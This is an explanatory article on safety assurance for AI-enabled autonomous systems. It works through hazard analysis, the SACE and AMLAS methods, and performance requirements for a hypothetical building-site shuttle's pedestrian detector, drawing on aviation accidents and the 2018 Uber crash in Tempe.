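# Assurance and safety engineering requirements for AI-enabled autonomous systems

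## What is safety assurance, and why do learned components make it harder?

Safety assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers developed its methods for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and other machinery whose failures can kill people. Assurance does not guarantee safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe it as having good reasons to believe that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely, with the rate given as a number such as once in a million demands.

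These methods were developed for machines whose behaviour someone had specified in advance. An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without direct human control of each one. It usually contains at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. To train a component to recognise people in camera images, for example, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the component's answers match labelled examples. Nobody writes rules for what a person looks like, so much of what an assurance engineer would normally inspect does not exist.

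### An ordinary project

Engineers start by identifying a system's hazards, which are states of the system that can, in some surroundings, lead to harm. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, gives the examples of a car whose brakes release unintentionally and an aircraft that lacks a stall warning. Engineers try to remove each hazard or, if they can't, to reduce it, and they keep looking for new ones because remedies introduce hazards of their own. For instance, a designer who can't remove every source of fire may add a suppression system, and then has to consider what happens when that system fails.

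This work produces safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what the system or a part of it must do, or not do, to keep a hazard under control. Validation checks that the requirements and the system meet the real need in the real setting, and verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, summarises these as "did we build the right thing?" and "did we build the thing right?" Bloomfield and Rushby add that verification can in principle be exact, whereas validation depends on assumptions about the outside world, and getting those assumptions right is often the most error-prone part of the process. They also count as verification the easily forgotten task of showing that anything in the product that no requirement called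 for does no harm. For example, a programmer who needs three trigonometric functions may install an entire mathematics library, and the rest of the library must then be shown to be harmless.

The team then assembles its evidence into a structured argument, the safety case. The last step is acceptance. Assurance informs this step, but an accountable person or authority must decide whether the residual risk (what remains after all the safety measures) permits a stated use.

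### The site shuttle

A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries tools and materials around a large building site at 5 metres per second, about the speed of a person running. Pedestrians use the same paths. Cameras send images to a pedestrian detector, a trained neural network that marks the people it finds in each image, and a conventional program brakes if anyone is in the way. The detector finishes training before delivery and does not keep learning in use. The most important hazard is the shuttle moving towards a person without braking in time.

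### The 4+1 principles

Hawkins and colleagues argued in 2013 that a few principles underlie all software safety standards, even though the standards differ between industries in vocabulary and much else. They call the set "4+1" because four principles state what engineers must show about the software, and the fifth governs how confident they must be in each thing they show.

In some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients at a set rate, the software could read a single keystroke as several, so that 10 millilitres an hour became 100. A general requirement that software be "correct" would not prompt anyone to look for this fault. The first principle therefore calls for requirements that address the software's specific contributions to hazards. Teams working on conventional systems identify these contributions with fault trees, which work backwards from an unwanted event to its possible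 causes, or with HAZOP studies, in which a group considers what would happen if each output were late, wrong or missing.

Much of this carries over to the shuttle. Analysts already treat software as a black box at this stage, and "reports no person when a person is in the path" describes a neural network's failure as well as a hand-written program's. The difficulty is making the requirement complete and checkable. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultant's report for the British nuclear regulator, points out that if engineers could state the right output for every possible input, they could probably build the function without machine learning. Engineers therefore can't list all the detector's correct outputs, so they can't list all its wrong ones either. For example, someone can decide whether a worker lying under a lorry with only his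 boots showing counts as a pedestrian, but there are indefinitely many cases like it.

A well-known accident illustrates the second principle, that the intent of a requirement must survive as engineers break it down into detail. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, failed to slow down and hit an embankment; two of the 70 people aboard died. The high-level requirement, that the spoilers and thrust reversers must not deploy until the aircraft is on the ground, was sound. In the software, "on the ground" meant (in simplified form) more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down tilted, with weight on one side, and the wheel that did touch slid over the water without spinning up. The software therefore followed its specification exactly when it did not treat the aircraft as on the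 ground.

Engineers guard against this with traceability. They link each detailed requirement to the one above it, and reviewers check whether the meaning has been preserved. Hawkins and colleagues think the standards are already weak here, better at recording the links than at protecting the intent. For a learned component, the links stop at a broad requirement such as "identify people in the image". The team then collects labelled pictures, which in Adelard's account become the real specification. Dstl likewise describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements. After the Warsaw accident, investigators could read the two conditions and see what they left out. The shuttle's detector contains no such written conditions, so if few of its training pictures show people in rain hoods, that gap is present only in a large collection of images.

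The third principle, which the standards treat most fully, is that requirements must be satisfied. Teams usually check this by combining testing, expert review and, for the most critical code, mathematical proof. For a trained detector, only testing still provides much evidence. A reviewer learns almost nothing from reading the network's numerical parameters, and proving that the network finds people would require an exact definition of how a person appears in an image. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can usefully show that the program executing the network has no run-time errors, but it can't show whether the network detects people.

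Each test also provides less evidence for a learned component than for a conventional one. An engineer who has tested a simple controller at two settings can often argue that it will also work at the settings between them. Adelard says a learned model's output is often a "poorly behaved function" of its input, with odd results in unexpected places, so success on two similar images does not establish success on a third. Nor can testing make up for the loss of the other kinds of evidence, because critical systems need failure rates too low for any feasible number of tests to demonstrate.

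Some dangers come from the design itself. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 out of Perth gave its crew false indications and dangerous autopilot commands. One accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly stopped using it. But restarting the unit cleared the record of that failure, so when the backup accelerometer also failed, the software went back to using the first. The fourth principle requires engineers to identify and mitigate such hazardous behaviour, as well as ordinary coding errors that could hurt someone. Teams do this by reviewing their design decisions and asking what each could lead to.

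A trained network offers far fewer decisions to examine, and Adelard considers it often very difficult, or even meaningless, to attribute a failure to particular numbers inside the model. To fix a fault in the accelerometer logic, a programmer can change that logic and retest around it. Retraining the detector on more pictures of hooded workers changes its behaviour on every picture, including those it used to get right. The shuttle's makers then have to repeat all the tests, and they may well find new errors.

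The remaining principle, the "+1", is that confidence must be proportional to the software's contribution to risk. Most standards apply it through graded levels, which require more rigorous development and checking when the possible outcome is worse. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England meets it another way. Its reactor has a computerised protection system and an independent hard-wired one. The operator needs less confidence in the software because the hard-wired system can protect the reactor if the computerised one fails.

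A rigorous development process gives confidence in conventional code because each stage catches faults from the stage before. Adelard doubts that this holds for most machine-learning models. Good practice is still changing quickly, and complying with it can't remove faults that nobody can locate. The shuttle's makers could follow the most demanding procedures available and still have only slightly better reasons to trust the detector. The Sizewell approach, which makes a simpler component responsible for some of the safety, looks more promising, and Bloomfield and Rushby base their whole recommendation on it.

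Specialists differ on how much of the older discipline still applies. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, hold that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, take conventional safety-critical systems as the standard to reach. They look for the causes of uncertainty that keep assurance arguments for AI-based systems below that standard, and claim only that their extensions may partly close the gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic about the learned component itself, and judge it infeasible at present to understand it well enough for strong assurance. These views are closer than they sound. The five principles still fairly describe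 what a safety argument has to cover, and the remaining disagreement is over how much of that can ever be supported by evidence about the learned component.

### Harm without a fault

A worker crosses the shuttle's path carrying a sheet of plasterboard upright, so that only his fingers and boots show. The cameras capture sharp images, but the network does not detect a person in them. The braking program receives no detection, so it does not brake, and the shuttle hits him. Engineers later examine every part and find that each one works as built.

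The shuttle had a functional insufficiency, a weakness in specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has failed. In this case, the detector could not recognise a person behind a large object. The worker with his plasterboard was the triggering condition, the circumstance in the surroundings that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. The weakness had been there since delivery, and the shuttle could have run for months without anyone discovering it.

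*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a similar accident, in which a pedestrian is hidden from an automated car. The car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do because the specification omits hidden areas that may contain people. The presence of a pedestrian in such an area triggers the failure. The remedy starts with adding these areas to the specification. Engineers can then derive the requirement that the training data contain labelled examples of them.

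Two international standards apply to road vehicles: ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a photodetector that has lost sensitivity under the first standard and airborne particles that scatter a sensor's signal under the second. Some problems fall partly under both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture in. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 keeps insufficiencies separate from faults because they need different countermeasures, though keeping the two sets of documents consistent takes extra work. The shuttle shows why the countermeasures differ. A spare camera protects people when the first camera breaks, but it doesn't help with the plasterboard, because a second camera beside the first sends the same detector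 much the same picture.

Accidents like the one in Warsaw happened before machine learning was widely used. A learned component makes them harder to prevent because its developers cannot read through its rules to find the missing case.

### Why "non-determinism" is usually the wrong diagnosis

Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a fixed model, one that has stopped learning, gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so it is also consistently right or consistently wrong on that input. The shuttle's detector will therefore miss the worker every time it receives the identical image of the plasterboard. People often explain such misses by saying that learned components are non-deterministic, but for a fixed model this is mostly a mistake.

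However, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme found in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* that a fixed model with fixed input can produce different numerical results on different computing platforms, and sometimes on the same one. This is a good reason to test on the hardware that will go into the vehicle, but it does not explain why the detector fails on plasterboard. The detector is hard to predict because nobody knows whether its answer will be right for an image it has never received.

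Probability enters through the surroundings. Pai defines a model's probability of failure by adding up how often each input occurs, counting only the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ Pr(x) · w(x), where w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to input x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shuttle's detector misses every worker carrying a large sheet but detects everyone else. On a site where one encounter in 10,000 involves such a worker, the detector's probability of failure per encounter is 1 in 10,000. When the interior work begins and the proportion rises to one in 100, the probability of failure rises a hundredfold, although the detector itself has not changed.

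### An accurate model and a safe system

Developers usually report a model's performance as a score, such as the share of test images it gets right. Safety is a property of the whole shuttle in its surroundings, so a model's score can make the shuttle look safer or less safe than it is. A perfect detector does not help a person who steps out from behind a container three metres ahead, because at an illustrative speed of 5 metres per second the shuttle covers that distance in 0.6 seconds. A detector that often misses distant people may do no harm, provided it finds them reliably while the shuttle still has room to stop. An accuracy score also counts all errors equally, although a false alarm halts the shuttle for a moment and a missed pedestrian can be fatal.

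Misses are also correlated. If the detector missed a person in one image out of 100 (another invented figure) and the misses were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. But the worker with the plasterboard looks nearly the same in each successive image, so a detector that misses him once will probably keep missing him.

Turning a system's safety requirement into a required score for the model therefore takes a derivation specific to the machine. Pai attempts this for an aircraft system in which a neural network looks for no-entry signs at an airport so that the system can warn pilots approaching one. Because the pilots also watch for the signs, a lost warning counts as a minor failure and may occur at most once per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree allots part of that rate to signs the learned component misses, allowing 4 misses in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this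 figure, assuming that an average four-hour flight passes two signs. The component judges a sequence of twelve images and confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. Pai needs this rule to derive a limit on how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

He did this exercise because existing aviation guidance does not explain how to derive the model's targets from the safety objective. Guidance for road vehicles has much the same problem. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO 21448 suggests that makers of highly automated vehicles break down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into verifiable performance targets for each component, but it is vague about how to do this.

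## What must be specified before the system is designed?

Pai started from a narrow task and a stated limit on lost warnings, so he could calculate how often a network could be allowed to miss an airport sign. Most projects start from a vaguer goal, such as "carry materials around the site without hurting anyone". Engineers can't design or test against such a goal, so they first have to settle where the machine will work, what could go wrong there, and how it must behave.

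Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out a method for this work in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Two of them, Hawkins and Habli, also wrote the 4+1 principles. SACE comes from the University of York and reached version 1.1 in July 2026. It has eight stages, each ending with an argument that its results are good enough to build on. The first four stages produce the specification. Teams repeat stages as they learn more, so parts of the specification will change after design has begun.

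### Stage 1: the operating context

The team first writes down what the system will do by itself. This may be only part of what the machine can do. For example, an office delivery robot might drive itself but rely on a person to load the parcels. If a human has to supervise the machine and intervene, the team also records who is responsible for what.

Next, the team describes the conditions in which it intends the system to operate by itself, such as place, weather, speed and traffic. Road vehicle engineers call this description the operational design domain (ODD), while SACE calls it the operational domain model in any industry. The ODD is also a commitment, since *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) defines it as the subset of driving conditions within which the makers must assure safe operation.

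An ODD must specify whether conditions it does not list are inside or outside the domain. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes for this in OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM. The restrictive mode excludes anything not listed, and the permissive mode includes it. If the shuttle's makers never considered fog and so left it out, a restrictive ODD forbids running in fog and a permissive one allows it. The restrictive mode is the safer default, but it protects people only if something or someone detects the fog.

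The level of detail is harder to get right. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the categories "walls" and "doors" are too coarse for an office robot that navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, because the sensor may not detect a translucent door. In their example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, children and adults need separate entries. But every extra distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, so a team that tried to distinguish everything would never finish.

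The team then writes operating scenarios, each a sequence of events within the domain. In one scenario, the robot and an office worker approach the same blind corner from opposite sides.

The team validates the ODD by checking its scope and level of detail. People with varied experience review the scenario descriptions, often using simulations that illustrate them. The team can also compare the scenarios with records from systems already in operation to look for encounters that no scenario covers.

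### Tying each condition to behaviour

An ODD specifies where the machine may operate but not what it must be able to do there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), of the automated-driving company Torc Robotics, argue in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that safety work on automated driving suffers from this omission. They propose specifying competencies, each of which combines a behaviour, the conditions in which the vehicle must perform it and a measure of success. An example is changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. In their specification for lane changes, the smallest acceptable gap grows in rain, fog or darkness. They offer their list of 21 behaviours as an illustration, and it would need adapting to a building site.

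The shuttle shows why the tie matters. Suppose its ODD says "dry and wet paths". A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. All the figures are invented. At 5 metres per second with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the shuttle travels 2.5 metres before it starts to slow. On a dry path it decelerates at 2.5 m/s² and brakes over another 5 metres, for a total stopping distance of 7.5 metres. On a wet path it decelerates at only 1.25 m/s², so braking takes 10 metres and the total rises to 12.5 metres.

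A team that included wet paths in the ODD but calculated stopping distances for a dry one might require the detector to find people at 10 metres, the dry stopping distance plus a 2.5-metre margin. In the rain, the shuttle would then hit a stationary person at 2.5 metres per second, even though it was inside its ODD and every part was working as designed.

Even "wet" may be too coarse a condition, because stopping distance also depends on gradient. A 5 per cent downhill slope reduces the available deceleration by roughly 0.5 m/s² and raises the wet stopping distance to about 19 metres. The makers must therefore either limit the gradient in the ODD or lower the speed on slopes.

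A list of conditions also leaves out how often each one occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. With the proportions of cats and dogs actually found in Germany, accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. Neither tester learned how the classifier would perform in use, even though both covered every listed category. Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the ODD, including dependencies such as warmer weather in summer. Pai's formula for the probability of failure requires the same information.

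### Stage 2: hazardous scenarios

In the second stage, the team looks for scenarios that could end in harm. In conventional failure analysis, engineers ask what happens if a sensor fails or a message arrives late. Hawkins and colleagues want them to analyse the system's decisions too, because an autonomous machine has no human operator to handle what its designers did not expect. A decision can also be dangerous when nothing has failed and the machine has the right information. They give the example of an insulin pump that correctly registers a patient's rising blood sugar but leaves the infusion rate unchanged.

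The method breaks each operating scenario into steps. At some steps the system needs an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle in its path. At others it has to choose an action. For each choice, the analysts list the true state of the world, what the system takes that state to be, and the available options, and then they judge the outcome of every combination. Part of the analysis for the shuttle would look like this:

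| Person in the path? | Software registers a person? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brake to a stop | Safe, if enough distance remains |
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Brake to a stop | A vehicle behind may hit the shuttle |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

An analyst who considered only detector failures would find the third row and probably miss the second. The fourth row is easy to overlook because stopping seems cautious. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same problem for a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there.

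The stage produces a list of hazardous scenarios, each naming the activity, the state of the surroundings and the decision. In one scenario for the shuttle, it would be following its route, a person would be in the path, and the shuttle would maintain its speed. The scenario omits what the software detected, because a mistaken picture of the world is only one possible cause, and so it covers both collisions in the table. Analysts may also record what makes the outcome worse, such as a wet floor or the victim being a small child.

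A qualified person who is independent of the analysis can validate the list by reviewing the scenarios and the reasoning behind them. Or the team can do a further analysis, for example by simulating scenarios to look for situations or decisions missing from the first.

### Stage 3: the safe operating concept

The team now specifies how the system must behave to keep those scenarios under control. SACE calls the result the safe operating concept. It contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", a set of safety requirements for the whole system and, where necessary, tighter operating limits for particular conditions. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might, for example, continue to a safe place at low speed. (What a machine should do once it has left its domain altogether is a separate design problem.)

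SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", and there may be no agreed definition. Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation on automated cars in which none of three proposed standards won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver.

The safety requirements refer only to behaviour visible from outside the machine. One requirement for the shuttle could be, "When a person is in its path, the shuttle shall stop at least 2.5 metres before reaching them." It doesn't mention cameras or brakes, so the designers can choose how to meet it. It also follows a template that SACE recommends to reduce ambiguity, with the trigger first and the required response second.

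The team validates the concept by going through each hazardous scenario and justifying the claim that a system meeting the requirements would sufficiently control the risk. Developers and operators should give an independent view of this justification. In the shuttle's case, the team would find a gap, because the requirement to stop for people doesn't address the risk from the lorry behind. The makers would need another requirement, perhaps a limit on braking when nothing is close, or a site rule about following distances.

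The assumptions behind the requirements need checking too. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a car that must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. That distance depends on assumptions about both vehicles' brakes and road friction, and the team must validate and document them. For the shuttle, someone must measure deceleration on the site's own wet paths, with a full load.

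### Stage 4: requirements for the parts

In the fourth stage, the team breaks the requirements down for each subsystem and then for the components within it. The shuttle needs up to 12.5 metres to stop and must leave 2.5 metres to spare, so the detector must confirm a pedestrian by the time the person is 15 metres away. This requirement depends on three others: the shuttle must not exceed 5 metres per second, the brakes must act within half a second of the confirmation, and they must slow the shuttle by at least 1.25 m/s² in the wet. If the supplier's brakes need 0.7 seconds, the detection distance rises to 16 metres. SACE calls for engineers to revisit the other requirements whenever a component can't meet its own.

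Validation at this stage means checking whether the detailed requirements, taken together, still mean what the original requirement meant. A recorded link between them isn't enough, as the Warsaw accident showed. The team also has to explain why meeting the detailed requirements would satisfy the original one. For a neural network, the team can explain this only in part. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025), for example, contrasts the requirement "Always detect pedestrians" with the raw pixels that the network processes.

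The 15-metre requirement assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 metres per second (also an invented figure) covers 6.75 metres in the 4.5 seconds that a wet stop takes, far more than the margin. The shuttle would hit them while still moving at about 2 metres per second. The makers could require confirmation at a greater distance or assume that people will step aside, but that assumption belongs in the safety case, where others can challenge it.

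The 15-metre requirement also does not protect a person who steps out from behind a container 3 metres ahead. That case needs a requirement on the shuttle's behaviour. To stop within 3 metres on a wet path, even with no margin, the shuttle must pass the container at no more than about 2.2 metres per second. The ODD must then specify where people could be hidden from the shuttle, and on a building site those places change every week.

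"Pedestrian" also needs a definition. A child is smaller than an adult in the image and may run. The makers could exclude children from the ODD because the site is fenced, but the shuttle's safety would then depend partly on the fence. The shuttle must surely stop for a person lying on the path after a fall, yet a team could collect thousands of pictures of "pedestrians" without including anyone lying down. "Confirm" could mean a detection in one image or in several. If it means several, the camera may have to first detect the person at well over 15 metres.

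### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

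The car was driving itself under the supervision of one operator, who was supposed to intervene in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its ineffective oversight of operators. The driving system reported no failure of any sensor or other part. This is how it classified the woman and predicted her movement:

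| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Static, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Static, then travelling along the next lane |
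| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and previous positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so each time it treated the woman as a new object with no past movement. It treated anything classified as "other" as static, and it did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from crossings. It could have inferred from her movement that she was crossing only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

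Uber had deliberately programmed the delay in braking because it feared violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. If avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or braking too abruptly, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real, or the operator could take over, though the system did not alert her. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard to lessen the impact.

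The car was operating within Uber's limits. It was on a mapped route, on a dry road, at no more than 45 mph, and Uber had not restricted driving at night. It also detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, when the woman was about 107 metres away. By the shuttle's formula, a car at that speed with the same half-second delay needs about 38 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². The system would therefore have met a requirement to detect an object in good time. Uber needed a requirement to recognise, in time to stop, that someone was moving into the car's path.

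SACE first appeared in 2022, so Uber could not have used it, and hindsight makes gaps easier to find. Still, some of these gaps are exactly what its early stages look for. A scenario list for city streets should include people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber knew that people did this. It trained its operators with dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered real ones while testing. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Comparing the software's assumptions with this experience would have exposed the missing goal.

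Analysing decisions would have exposed the suppressed braking. One row of that analysis covers the case where an obstacle is in the path, the software has registered it, and the car continues for another second. Stage 1 would have required Uber to write down that the operator was the main protection in that case, and Stage 3 would have required it to justify relying on her. I don't think one can claim more than that, because Uber chose the delay knowingly and might have defended it.

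It is less certain that SACE's earlier stages would have caught the tracking software's rule for discarding positions. Stage 2 would have marked "person moving into the path, car continues" as hazardous, but would not have revealed that this rule could cause it. A reviewer of the tracker's requirements in Stage 4 might have found the rule by asking what happens when a classification changes. Otherwise, it could only have been found in the later stages, which examine the design itself.

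A specification could have stated how well the software had to perform, but it could not have made the software classify the woman correctly, and testing would still have had to show whether the software met the requirement. A specification also would not have kept the operator's eyes on the road. SACE covers work done before deployment, not the supervision of staff during operation.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a designated crossing, keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and remove the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and braked in time. This suggests that the changes would have prevented this crash, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. The Board also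 recommended that the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which had been voluntary. NHTSA (2020) replied to this recommendation.

### When the surroundings can't be fully specified

The method cannot cover every scenario in open environments such as streets and building sites, because nobody can list everything that happens in them. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the set of scenarios in a complex, open environment such as an urban street is too large to specify exhaustively. Some scenarios inside the ODD will therefore go unidentified, and those receive no analysis and no specific protection. Adding probabilities doesn't help, because a model of the listed conditions does not cover the unlisted ones.

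An incomplete specification can still be useful if its makers state the gaps, limit the harm those gaps can cause, and keep looking for others. The shuttle's makers can state that they have not derived a distance for people who walk towards it, or that they have no evidence about people lying down. Stating this takes little effort, and it shows whoever decides whether to accept the system which gaps they would be accepting.

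Limiting the harm takes more thought, because a restrictive ODD excludes unlisted weather but does not exclude the worker carrying plasterboard along an ordinary path in ordinary conditions. Lowering the shuttle's speed helps whatever he is carrying, because it shortens the stopping distance and softens any impact. The makers can also write a requirement that depends less on a complete list, such as stopping for any solid object above a certain size. This would cover a child, a fallen worker and a sheet of plasterboard. It would also cause more unnecessary stops for things like loose packaging, and a developer may respond to false alarms by delaying the system's reaction, as Uber did for one second.

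The makers can then use monitoring to test the specification, comparing the shuttle's daily encounters with their scenarios. They can decide beforehand which discoveries will halt its use until someone has revised the analysis. Uber's experience suggests that collecting encounters is easier than acting on them, since its operators had already met jaywalkers and the software still had no goal for them. The shuttle's own records can also omit dangerous encounters. If the detector misses a person on the ground and the shuttle happens to pass half a metre to one side, the log shows an uneventful trip. The makers therefore need reports from the workers, or a camera that doesn't depend on the same detector, to learn about the encounters that matter most.

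## What evidence is required for a machine-learned component?

The shuttle's specification requires its detector to confirm anyone in the path by the time they are 15 metres away. Developers can't train or test a neural network against that requirement alone, because it doesn't specify how often the network may miss someone, in what conditions, or which images would show that it works.

In 2021, researchers at York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for settling these points. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it using the example of a car that must stop at stop signs. AMLAS starts where SACE's fourth stage ends, with the safety requirements that the system's engineers have assigned to one component. Each of its six stages ends with an argument that the stage's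 results are good enough.

| Stage | Main artefacts | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of its role, the system and the surroundings | Which hazard does each requirement control, and what else must work for it to do so? |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements on performance and robustness; results of validating them | Could a model meet every figure and still miss someone it had to find? |
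| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; three separate data sets; a log of how the team made them | Who or what is missing from the pictures? |
| 4. Model learning | The chosen model; a log of development decisions; internal test results | How many candidates did the team compare on the same test pictures? |
| 5. Model verification | Results on pictures the developers never had; any mathematical proofs | Did anyone who trained the model help to choose these pictures? |
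| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions; results of tests on the real hardware | Is the model in the vehicle the one that passed? |

Teams return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem in a later one. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, for example, they may have to tighten a Stage 2 requirement and collect more pictures in Stage 3.

### From 15 metres to a miss rate

Paterson and colleagues start from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then allow for the camera supplying many images of each sign. In their example, the detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of it. False reports of a sign must occur in fewer than 1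 per cent of images, because needless braking causes rear-end collisions. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a sign beside a slip road does not apply to cars staying on the motorway.

The shuttle needs the same kinds of requirement. Suppose, with invented figures, that its camera takes 10 images a second, so that the shuttle moves half a metre between one image and the next. The software confirms a person once the detector has found them in at least three of five successive images. The last of the five must come no later than 15 metres, so the first comes at 17, and the detector has to work at that distance. Its makers might write:

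- For at least 999 of every 1,000 people in the path, the detector shall find the person in three or more of the five images taken between 17 and 15 metres.
- The software shall confirm a person who isn't there no more than once in 10 hours of driving.
- The detector shall place each person within 0.3 metres, sideways, of their true position, so that it does not put someone in the path beside it.

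All these limits are also invented. A real manufacturer would have to derive its limits from the collision rate it could justify and the number of people the shuttle meets, much as Pai did for airport signs.

The first requirement is measured per person rather than per image, and this matters more than the exact figure. Suppose a detector finds the person in 95 per cent of images. If its misses were independent, it would fail to find someone in at least three of the five images about once in 860 encounters. But if one worker in 20 carries something that hides him from the detector in every image, and the detector always finds everyone else, it still scores 95 per cent while the shuttle fails to confirm one person in 20.

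Real detectors lie between these cases, since their misses tend to come in runs, as with the worker and his plasterboard. A faster camera helps little because it mostly adds nearly identical images. Testers therefore can't calculate the risk by multiplying miss rates for single images. They have to record whole encounters and count how many end without a confirmation. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Burton, 2023) likewise states a requirement for pedestrian detection over a sequence of images. The car's 95 per cent requirement is safe only if it applies to each sign separately. If testers pool the images of all the signs, a detector could pass while missing one sign in 20 in every image.

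### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

In the second stage, Paterson and colleagues replace the car's three requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard measure for object detectors combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers warn that one threshold is rarely enough for safety, and that the team must show that a detector scoring 0.90 would meet all three original requirements. That will be difficult, because a detector can miss more signs and still score 0.90 if it raises fewer false alarms. The shuttle's makers would do better to keep the three limits separate.

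Recall, the share of the people present whom the detector finds, counts only misses and can also mislead. Suppose a test includes 9,900 people on their feet, of whom the detector misses 50, and 100 people lying on the ground, of whom it misses 60. Recall is 98.9 per cent, although the detector misses most of the people lying on the ground. A test set full of people 5 metres away also raises recall, because they look large and are easy to find, but it provides no evidence about how well the detector finds people at 17 metres.

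The makers therefore have to apply the limit to each group and each condition that matters. AMLAS does this through robustness requirements, which state the range of conditions over which the performance figure must hold. For the stop signs, the conditions are rain, fog, the angle of glare, the general light level, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. With three or four levels for each, there are 1,728 combinations, though some will never occur. The shuttle's list would include dust, low sun, a wet lens, posture, clothing, and how much of the person is visible. Domain experts choose the conditions and ranges, so the list will include large carried objects only if one of them thinks of the worker with the plasterboard.

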